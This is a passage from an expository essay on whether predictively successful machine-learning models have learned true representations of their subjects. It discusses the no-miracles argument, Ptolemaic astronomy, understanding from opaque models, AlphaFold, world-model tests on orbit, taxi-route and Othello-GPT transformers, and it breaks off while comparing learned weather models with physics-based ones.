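In the example above, inaccurate models succeeded 10% of the time. Suppose the rate is really 25%, because many inaccurate models use shortcuts that work in the test data, and that 30% of all models still succeed. The share of accurate models is then (0.30 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25), about 0.077, and the probability that a successful model is accurate falls from 0.75 to about 0.23. The table shows the effect for 1,000 models.

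| Success rate of inaccurate models | Accurate models | Accurate and successful | Inaccurate but successful | Chance that a successful model is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 225 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 18% | 167 | 150 | 150 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 77 | 69 | 231 | 0.23 |

An observer would count 300 successes in every row. Measuring the rate in the first column directly requires knowing which models are inaccurate, which is what the argument is supposed to establish. The rate is probably high for held-out accuracy, since a shortcut that works in the training data will usually work in test data from the same source. Predictions of new kinds of cases are a better basis for the argument, and Rowbottom and colleagues restrict it to systems with many successful novel predictions. Stress tests help in the same way, by lowering the rate at which inaccurate models pass.

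The overall success rate is also harder to observe than it looks, because researchers tend to publish successes more readily than failures. Suppose they train 1,000 models, of which 150 succeed, and publish all 150 successes but only 350 of the failures. A reader would calculate a success rate of 30% and, using the original rates of 90% and 10%, arrive at a probability of 0.75. The true success rate of 15% gives 0.375. The answer also depends on the comparison class. AlphaFold 2 could be grouped with protein predictors, neural networks or all AI systems in science, and these groups probably have different success rates.

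### Quasi-representations and naked predictions

*Explaining AI's successes* (2026), a later paper by the same group, defends a weaker version of the argument. It argues that predictive success supports the existence of "quasi-representations" inside a model, which are things that would count as representations if they were about something. For example, part of GraphCast, a network that forecasts global weather, might correspond to part of the atmosphere, whether or not it is "about" the atmosphere in the way a sentence is. This version avoids the dispute over whether networks can represent anything, and the paper presents it as compatible with some forms of anti-realism. But it doesn't avoid the problem in the table. If models without the right internal correspondences often succeed, success is still weak evidence that a given model has them.

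The view at the other extreme is that predictions need no account of what exists. In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, Hooker and Hooker (2018) describe the output of machine learning as "naked predictions", numbers without any interpretation of what the world contains. They ask whether science could consist of such predictions alone. They find that a defender of naked prediction has an answer to most of the advantages that scientists claim for theories. For instance, someone who knows the law of gravitation can apply it to another solar system, but the defender can reply that a model relating inputs to outputs in that system would do just as well.

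That answer is weaker than it sounds, because a purely statistical model of the other system needs data from it, while an astronomer can apply the law before anyone has collected much. Hooker and Hooker also say that with more data, machine learning converges on the predictions of a true model. At best, this holds for the conditions that produced the data. In the previous section's two-variable example, unlimited data and perfectly known frequencies still didn't determine what would happen if somebody set X.

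Hooker and Hooker defend realism because people value knowing what the world is made of for its own sake. But they doubt that a successful model would supply this knowledge. They imagine Newton training a network on astronomical data and looking inside it for the law of gravitation. They expect he would have found hundreds of pages of numerical relationships that no person could interpret.

Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, discusses a project by Lemos and colleagues, who trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system. They then recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the network with a method that searches for simple equations. But they had built Newton's second and third laws into the network, along with the assumption that forces act between pairs of bodies. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The project shows that a network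 can contain a law in recoverable form, at least when its builders already know roughly what kind of law to look for.

### Ptolemy and Copernicus

Astronomy offers a historical test of both views. In the second century Claudius Ptolemy described a system with a stationary Earth near its centre. Each planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around the Earth on a larger circle. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published a system in which the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. He was right about this arrangement, but his predictions were not much better than Ptolemy's. Tables based on either system could misplace Mars by several degrees.

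A simplified version with steady motion on circles shows why. Let the Earth be 1 unit from the Sun and Mars 1.52 units. In the Copernican arrangement, one finds the direction from the Earth to Mars by taking the arrow from the Sun to Mars and subtracting the arrow from the Sun to the Earth. In the Ptolemaic arrangement, one starts at the Earth, goes 1.52 units in the same direction as the Sun-to-Mars arrow to reach the centre of the epicycle, and then goes 1 unit in the direction from the Earth to the Sun. Subtracting an arrow is the same as adding its reverse, so the two arrangements always agree. If the Earth is at 0 degrees and Mars at 90 degrees as seen from the Sun, both place Mars at about 123 degrees in the Earth's sky.

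Astronomers used Ptolemy's system for well over a thousand years, although it was wrong about which bodies move. This is awkward for the simple no-miracles argument because it shows that a model can predict positions in the sky well while being wrong about the arrangement of the planets.

A realist can reply that part of Ptolemy's model was accurate. His epicycle for Mars plays the role of the Earth's orbit. He gave it a radius of 39.5 and the large circle a radius of 60, a ratio of 0.658, and the modern ratio of the Earth's orbit to that of Mars is 0.656. The epicycle looks like a good example of a quasi-representation. Ptolemy did not think of it as the Earth's orbit, but it matched that orbit in relative size, which helps to explain why his predictions worked. However, identifying the accurate part of the model required a better theory. Someone who had only Ptolemy's success to go on could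 have concluded that something in the system corresponded to the heavens, but not that it was the size of the epicycle rather than the stationary Earth. Users of an opaque network are in a worse position, since Ptolemy's readers could at least see the parts of his model.

Andreas Osiander, who oversaw the printing of Copernicus's book, defended the naked-prediction view in an unsigned preface. He told readers that astronomical hypotheses need not be true, or even probable, as long as the calculations agree with observation. This advice did little harm when astronomers were predicting positions in the sky, but Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems differ on how Venus should look. Ptolemy placed Venus always between the Earth and the Sun, so its lit side would mostly face away from us and it could never appear nearly full. If Venus circles the Sun, it passes behind the Sun and does appear nearly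 full, which Galileo saw through his telescope in 1610. A model fitted only to positions could have reproduced every table in use without predicting phases.

Even this success did not single out the true theory. Tycho Brahe had proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth, and this arrangement would produce the same phases. The yearly shift in the apparent positions of nearby stars is a more direct sign of the Earth's motion, but it was too small to measure until the 1830s.

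The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* uses the same history to argue that understanding goes beyond prediction. According to the essay, predictive accuracy barely improved when Newton's theory replaced Ptolemy's, but one law now covered orbits, falling apples and tides. The claim about accuracy is mistaken, because Johannes Kepler's tables of 1627, which used elliptical orbits and preceded Newton's theory, were far more accurate than earlier ones. The law's breadth is a better argument for realism than accuracy alone, because a false theory is less likely to predict orbits, apples and tides together than orbits alone. By this standard, most black-box models have passed an easy test, since developers usually train and assess them on one kind of outcome.

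### Understanding a phenomenon through an opaque model

Even if a model represents its subject accurately, its users may not learn why anything happens. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that opacity is usually not the main reason. Her first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which counters of two colours sit on a board. A counter moves whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours share its colour, and the board ends up segregated. The model shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences, and people can learn this without knowing its programming language or where each counter went. Whether the model explains segregation in real cities depends on evidence that people there move for such reasons. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon "link uncertainty".

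Sullivan applies the idea to Deep Patient, a network trained on the records of about 700,000 hospital patients to predict 78 medical conditions, including schizophrenia. Its success shows that records contain enough information to predict schizophrenia to some degree, but it does not explain why a patient develops the illness. Sullivan attributes this to missing evidence about how the indicators in the records relate to the disease. She contrasts Deep Patient with an equally opaque network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. The link is much firmer there because doctors already have a good deal of evidence connecting the look of a mole with melanoma.

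Sullivan accepts that extreme opacity would be an obstacle, since people could learn little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. She thinks neural networks are not that opaque, because developers know how they are built and trained and can find out roughly which features matter, for example with maps that highlight the influential parts of an image. But developers can know how a network was trained without knowing what it learned. Schelling's readers knew which factor to investigate because the rule about neighbours was explicit. Someone who wants to reduce the link uncertainty of Deep Patient first has to find out which patterns it relies on, and its opacity makes that hard. Similarly, researchers could ask doctors about the asthma rule only because a readable model had exposed it. Opacity is thus often a cause of link uncertainty, so the two are not really competing explanations.

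Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied to Sullivan in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022). They argue that her claim is true for a weak sense of understanding, but is then not very significant. For a strong sense, which requires explaining why something happens, they think people's poor grasp of the networks does limit what people can understand by using them.

Beisbart later spelled out what the strong notion requires. A person who understands why something happened has an explanation that is correct in the main respects, accepts it with good reason, and can reason with it, for instance about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. Beisbart then asks what explanation a network could supply. A network's weather forecast can be written as an argument: certain facts about today's weather hold, the weather depends on such facts in the way the network's function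 describes, and therefore tomorrow will be stormy. The second premise may be true, but it is not recognisably a law, a cause or a mechanism. A conventional simulation's forecast can be written in the same form, but its programmers put in the equations of fluid motion, which physicists also use to explain many other things.

Beisbart allows that a network may contain an explanation, because its function might break down into steps that correspond to physical laws. But he argues that scientists who have only trained a network and checked its predictions typically do not know whether its function breaks down this way, so they cannot accept or use any explanation it contains. His position is therefore more modest than it first appears, and compatible with much of Sullivan's. He agrees that scientists can use networks to gather information that helps them explain things as part of a wider investigation.

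Sullivan has since moved somewhat closer to her critics. *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares machine-learning models with highly simplified models like Schelling's, which can support true conclusions about the world without resembling it. To draw such conclusions, a user needs a kind of key to translate facts about the model into claims about its subject. Sullivan grants that the key for a particular network may be unknown, and that opacity may start to matter at this point.

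Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that more accurate models can give scientists less understanding. Neuroscientists build models that predict how a brain cell will respond to an image or a movement. The older models were simple, often little more than weighted sums, and scientists could foresee, for example, that more light on the region that excites a cell would raise the predicted response. Neural networks predict the responses much better, but scientists can't anticipate their output in this way. Chirimuuta adopts the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. An oracle that always answered correctly would fail this criterion. Chirimuuta claims a trade-off only for models of what brain cells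 compute, and says that it doesn't automatically extend to other uses of machine learning, even within neuroscience.

Chirimuuta accepts that an intelligible model need not be true, and on the account she favours, scientific understanding often comes from simplifications that are strictly false. Ptolemy's system, for example, was intelligible but wrong about why Mars sometimes seems to move backwards. An astronomer trained in it could tell without calculation that this would happen when Mars was on the inner part of its epicycle. A follower of Copernicus could foresee the same thing from the correct explanation, which is that the Earth overtakes Mars. For a doctor deciding on treatment, a model that is easy to follow but wrong about causes could be more dangerous than an opaque one, because the doctor is likely to trust it more.

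In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) recommend a less demanding notion of understanding. They call it "pragmatic understanding", the skill of using knowledge, tools and standards to reach scientific aims reliably. They compare opaque models with computer simulations, which some astronomers once dismissed as a poor substitute for theory but now accept. In this sense, a doctor could understand how to use the pneumonia model by knowing which decisions it is safe for. But that knowledge would come from familiarity with hospitals, not from the model's accuracy.

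### What AlphaFold 2 has explained

The debate over AlphaFold 2, which many headlines said had solved the "protein-folding problem," depends partly on how one defines that problem. Schuster, in *Understanding Protein Folding with Machine Learning Models? The Case of AlphaFold 2* (2026), argues that the problem combines several aims, and that the system's complexity and opacity limit how much it can directly help explain how proteins fold. She also argues that biologists have still gained understanding by using its predictions.

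Schuster sets four conditions for gaining understanding through a method: it should help scientists integrate information, give them new abilities, generate potential explanations and provide actual ones. She concludes from a review of published research that AlphaFold 2 has improved biologists' grasp of particular questions, and eventually their explanations, through a two-step process in which scientists work with its predictions. In a hypothetical case, a predicted structure might reveal a pocket that suggests how a drug blocks a protein. A biologist could test this idea by altering the pocket and seeing whether the drug stops working. If it did, the biologist would have evidence for the idea and would understand how the drug works, but not how AlphaFold 2 found the pocket or how the protein folded.

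A separate question is whether an unconfirmed AlphaFold prediction counts as scientific knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) presents three claims that cannot all be true if AlphaFold is opaque to everyone: (1) AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, (2) an unconfirmed prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from principles that are themselves scientific knowledge, and (3) scientific knowledge must be accessible to at least one person. The paper rejects the third claim and argues that science as a whole can know something that no individual knows or could find out.

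This solution only works if AlphaFold has learned a principle of protein folding, and the main evidence that it has is its predictive success. The paper therefore needs something like the no-miracles argument for folding, where that argument is weaker than it is for finished shapes. It would be simpler to give up the second claim and treat AlphaFold as an instrument with a known error rate. The paper rejects this by comparing it to a lottery, where knowing that one ticket in a million wins is not the same as knowing that a particular ticket will lose. But lottery odds are the same for every ticket, while AlphaFold bases each prediction on evidence about the particular protein and estimates how reliable each part of the structure is. Biologists could therefore rely on a structure without supposing that AlphaFold has learned any principle of folding, provided that those estimates are accurate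 for the kind of protein they are studying.

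## Experiments in simulated worlds with known rules

Researchers who build a simulated world know its rules, so they can check directly whether a trained network has learned them. Biologists cannot check AlphaFold 2 this way, because nobody has a complete account of protein folding to compare it with. In a simulated world, researchers can generate as many cases as they want, calculate the true state in each one, and change that state to see how the network responds. Since 2022, several groups have done this with planets, city streets and a board game. Most of their networks predicted almost perfectly, but the groups disagree about how much of the rules those networks had learned.

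### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation or only the shapes of the orbits. They simulated solar systems with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded each body's position every week or every six months. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values, spaced at about 1.4% of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters to predict the next item, or token, in each sequence. The training data covered 10 million solar systems, or 20 billion tokens.

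On held-out solar systems, the network's R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for, was above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. A planet moves little in a week, so simply predicting that it will stay where it is works fairly well. But the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's for the next position, and roughly 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

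### The inductive bias probe

Kepler's ellipses also predict orbits, so this accuracy could not show that the network had learned Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested how it learned new tasks. Many rules fit any small dataset, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of them rather than others. A physicist who sees the force on a planet at a few points will assume that the force depends on masses and distance. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate similarly after a little training.

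They call the test an inductive bias probe, although it uses only the network's outputs, whereas a probe in the usual sense reads a quantity off a network's internal activity. It has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a candidate world model, which assigns every input to a state.
2. They create many small datasets in which the correct output depends only on the state, for instance by giving each state a random label of 0 or 1.
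3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it a little further on the new task.
4. They run all the copies on the same new inputs and compare the outputs.

One of their simpler test worlds shows how the comparison works. A marker starts at the first of five positions on a line and moves right, moves left or stays at each step. The input is the list of moves, and the state is the marker's position. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. The table gives invented outputs for four copies.

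| Correct labels for positions 2 and 3 | Right, right, left (position 2) | Right, stay, stay (position 2) | Right, right (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network respects state if inputs in the same state get the same output. Here the two lists that end at position 2 get the same output in three of the four copies. A network distinguishes state if inputs in different states often get different outputs. The table contains eight comparisons between position 2 and position 3. A perfect network would give different outputs in four of them, and this one gives different outputs in three. The copy in the second row could have made its mistake by grouping lists without a move to the left, instead of lists with the same end point.

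Both measures are necessary, because a network that always answered 1 would respect state perfectly but distinguish nothing. A network that guessed at random would distinguish states as often as a perfect network, but would frequently give different outputs for the same state. Vafa and colleagues rescale the measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the five-position line, their transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, even though its top prediction for the next move was always legal.

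A planet's state consists of continuous quantities (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), so the orbit test used a more general version. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the network, each on 100 examples whose outputs were weighted sums of the state. They compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state as input. The network often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

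### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network's predictions of gravitational force. Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces on the eight planets of our solar system, the network still predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated two-body systems. They analysed its outputs with symbolic regression, a search for a short equation that reproduces a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different equations.

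| Sample | Equation that best fitted the network's outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five equations leave out distance. The same search on the oracle's outputs returned Newton's law for every sample, so it can find the law when the outputs follow it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had pieced together rules of thumb that do not generalise. The five equations are evidence that the network's outputs follow no single sensible law. They should not be taken as laws stored in the network, because symbolic regression always returns some equation, and on poor predictions it will probably return a different odd one each time.

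The oracle also had an advantage. When a star is much heavier than its planet, the planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so the network could not have inferred that mass from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' movements, and it did no better. Its outputs gave the equation F ∝ m₁/e^r.

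Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) mostly did poorly on a related task, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. The researchers gave them an orbit with ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked them to fill in the rest. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models might well do better.

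### What three design changes did

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. Liu's team mainly uses linear probes. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these activations. Researchers fit the weights so that the sum matches a quantity they already know, such as a planet's distance from its star. If the fit is close (R² near 1), a weighted sum is enough to recover the quantity from the activations, but the network may not use that quantity.

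The first problem was the rounding of coordinates to 7,000 values. The network represented each value by a list of 768 numbers, which were random at the start of training, so it had to learn from the data which values were close together. Liu and colleagues applied linear probes to the lists in the published network and recovered each coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86. In the recovered map, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces, although they acknowledge that it might store a better map in a form that linear probes miss.

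They studied the problem further with small networks that predicted a point swinging back and forth on a line. With V possible values and D training tokens, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, an equally good map of ten times as many values requires about 14 times as much data. The formula cannot hold at every scale, because it predicts a nearly perfect map for 7,000 values and 20 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues did find that progress slowed markedly with larger datasets. Using fewer values helped much more than making the lists longer.

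Their first change was to give the network exact coordinates instead of rounded ones. Small errors then grew until the simulated planet fell into its sun or flew away, because a network that forecasts many steps ahead has to use its own predictions as inputs. Their second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, which made the network better at correcting such errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted more accurately than networks trained on rounded coordinates.

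These two changes did not produce a precise representation of force. That also required changing the context length, which is the number of past positions the network receives.

| Past positions | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse | Accuracy of long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | lower |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | higher |

Linear probes could read the length, width and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly from the network with 100 positions. Liu and colleagues call this network Keplerian and the one with two positions Newtonian. A developer who chose between them by held-out accuracy would pick the Keplerian one. Liu and colleagues picked two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs no more, though this is a much weaker hint than building in Newton's second and third laws, as Lemos and colleagues did.

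### Are ellipses a failure?

In both studies, each planet is pulled only by its star, so its path is an exact ellipse. Kepler's description and Newton's therefore predict the same positions, much as the simplified Ptolemaic and Copernican systems did, and no held-out orbit from these simulators could favour Newton's. Real planets also pull on one another and depart slightly from their ellipses, and Le Verrier used such departures to locate Neptune. Representing forces would be more useful to a network trained on systems with these pulls. The Keplerian network learned a true regularity of its simulated world and would fail only if someone changed that world, for instance by adding a second planet with a strong pull.

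This excuse accounts for only part of what Vafa and colleagues found. The star is at one focus of the ellipse, so a network that represented the ellipse well would have the information needed to determine the force's direction. Yet the forces their network predicted were poor even for our own solar system.

The Newtonian result is also weaker than it sounds. For short time steps, Newton's equation says that

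next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line at constant speed. In Liu and colleagues' units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves 0.2 units per step and bends about 0.04 units towards its sun. If a network receives two positions and predicts the third correctly, subtracting the straight-line part from its prediction leaves the acceleration. All the suns in this simulation are equally strong, so acceleration here is equivalent to force. Any accurate network with this input must therefore calculate something equivalent to force, and the probe result adds little to what its accuracy already shows. The probe result also does not show that the network could handle a heavier sun or a second planet.

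Vafa and colleagues tested what a network could learn from a few examples of force, while Liu and colleagues looked for force in the activations. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) returned to the learning test in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, using transformers of about the original size. They scored the direction of the predicted force, which does not depend on the masses. The score is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. After fine-tuning on 25 force values per orbit, the plain network averaged 0.34. The best design averaged 0.54, the cosine of an angle of about 57 degrees. It predicted positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its internal representation of each planet would change from one time to the next.

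So unknown masses cannot fully explain the original failure, and design matters, as Liu and colleagues claim. But even the best network's forces often pointed far from the star, and these force scores come from a single training run of each design. More consistent physics did not always bring better forecasts, either. When Christou and colleagues added the extra task to the design that forecast positions best, the forecasts kept angular momentum, which stays constant on a real orbit, somewhat steadier, but their squared error more than doubled, from 0.063 to 0.144.

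### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The same orbits can be described correctly in two ways, whereas a street map is less ambiguous because an intersection either has a street leading east or does not. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One transformer learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of taxi rides, another from the shortest routes on maps with distances slightly altered to imitate varying traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

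Nearly all the turns these networks predicted were possible. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest available. A linear probe identified the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that checking one turn at a time is too easy a test, and they illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that is not full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions. Two positions may allow the same next move, and the same hundred moves after that, before their legal moves differ.

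They therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. The compression score is the share of such pairs for which the network allowed the same continuations. If two routes lead to different places, some continuations are possible from only one of them, and distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the network also allowed from only that place.

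The researchers also tested the networks with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another possible turn chosen at random, and the network had to continue from there.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
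| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | at least 99% |

A 1% chance of a detour at each turn cut the first network's valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network still produced 97% valid routes when half of its turns were detours, and 74% when three quarters were.

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by each network's routes. The random-walk network's map contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to routes from the true map, at the network's own error rate, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan.

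The random-walk network failed the compression test half the time and implied an impossible map, but it handled nearly every detour. The compression test is strict, since a network fails if there is any difference between the two sets of continuations to which it gives more than a small probability. A low score does not necessarily mean that a network will fail in use.

The training routes probably explain much of the difference between the networks. A taxi on the shortest route goes east because its destination lies that way, so the shortest-route network had no examples of what to do after a wrong turn. Random walks break the link between turns and destinations, much as a randomised trial breaks the link between a treatment and a doctor's reasons for giving it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the routes, though, because the random-walk network was also about 17 times larger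 and learned from 4.7 billion tokens rather than 120 million.

### The Othello dispute

The longest argument of this kind is about Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change to the player's colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

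Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games, without giving it the rules or the board. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The top predicted move was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship version and 0.01% for the random-move version. To test whether the network had memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any game that began with it. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

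Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, while nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a nonlinear probe, rather than the network it was reading, might have worked out the board. A control experiment by Li and colleagues makes this less likely. The same kind of probe got about 25% of squares wrong on a network with random weights, whose activations also preserve some information about the moves.

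Li and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by altering the network's activations until the probe reported a board that differed in one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. The network averaged 2.68 errors per position without the alteration and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could reach, for which the network could not have memorised the right answers, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

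*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the probe result with an analogy. In it, something keeps calling out legal moves in your game, and you discover that it has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your board. The interventions correspond to moving a seed and hearing the calls change to fit the new arrangement.

Li and colleagues thought the representation was nonlinear. Nanda and Lee (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear one by changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Suppose one number in the activations is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives +1 before Black's moves and −1 before White's. No fixed weight can turn this number into "black", but a nonlinear probe can combine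 it with whose turn it is. Nanda and Lee could also steer the network's predictions by adding simple vectors to its activations. This result largely removed the worry about powerful probes. It also showed that a probe can fail when researchers look for the right information in the wrong form.

A different doubt concerns the rules the network uses to update its representation of the board. In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued in an online post that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a limited set of situations. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe one finding from the post, a neuron that activates after a particular kind of trapping move and changes the network's representation of the trapped discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the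 network first updates its board representation and then uses it to find legal moves.

These accounts are compatible, because a network could keep an accurate representation of the board using many narrow rules, just as a person could do long multiplication from a memorised table. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) interprets Othello-GPT as having learned an internal model of both the board and the rules, but the evidence for a model of the board is stronger. Narrow rules matter if they fail to cover some positions. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Incomplete rules could produce this pattern, but so could any slightly unreliable method of tracking discs, because late positions result from many more flips.

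The training games also made a large difference when Vafa and colleagues, in their route study, applied the compression and distinction tests to both versions of Othello-GPT. The random-move version did well on both tests. The championship version usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board. When the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, it soon produced illegal games, while the random-move version continued almost perfectly. Anyone making a claim about Othello-GPT therefore needs to specify the version. It is again unclear how much of the gap comes from the random moves and how much from the random-move version having over 100 times as many training games.

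The inductive bias probe gave a less favourable result even for random games. Vafa and colleagues trained a new transformer on 20 million of them, and after fine-tuning it scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so by these measures training on Othello brought no benefit. The trained network also tended to treat two different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. Its original training had rewarded only the prediction of legal next moves, which does not always require knowing the whole board.

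But other results in the same paper suggest that the trained network had retained a good deal about the board. The researchers fine-tuned both transformers to judge after each move which colour had more discs. The one trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, and the one that started from random weights was right 75.4% of the time. The inductive bias probe may have failed to detect this advantage because it gives each copy only 100 examples, all from a narrow set of openings, with arbitrary labels.

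The interventions and the inductive bias probe also test different abilities. Li and colleagues showed that their network uses a representation of the board to predict legal moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network relies on the board when it learns something unrelated from a few examples. A network could do the first without the second, which would be enough for someone who only wants legal moves but not for a scientist who hopes to reuse the network on new questions about the same world.

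## Weather, protein and behaviour models under unfamiliar conditions

Meteorologists know a good deal about how air moves, though they can't look up the atmosphere's rules as they could those of Othello. They can disturb a learned weather model in ways whose effects they can predict from physics, or leave the strongest storms out of its training data, then check its forecasts. Chemists and psychologists have run similar tests on models of drug binding and human choice. In these tests, accuracy in familiar conditions was a poor guide to whether a model's responses made physical sense, and an even poorer guide to whether it could extrapolate.

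### How learned weather models work and score

Conventional forecasts come from programs that solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Developers of learned models instead train a network on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. FourCastNet, for example, takes the current values of 20 atmospheric variables around the globe and predicts their values six hours later. For a five-day forecast it does this 20 times, using each output as the next input.

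Most studies compare such networks with the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). These include HRES, a single detailed simulation, and the IFS ensemble, 50 simulations that start from slightly different conditions. The share of the 50 with rain gives a probability of rain.

In ordinary weather, learned models now usually forecast better than physics-based ones. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned models with the physics-based HRES over land in 2020. GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. All three predicted wind better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer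 models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, which produce their own ensembles. Its main score measures how far the forecast distribution lies from what happened, and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. For land temperatures three days ahead in 2022, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based IFS ensemble by 25% and WeatherGen by 17%. Some of that lead came from easily corrected errors in the IFS forecasts, since a standard statistical adjustment improved them by 14%.

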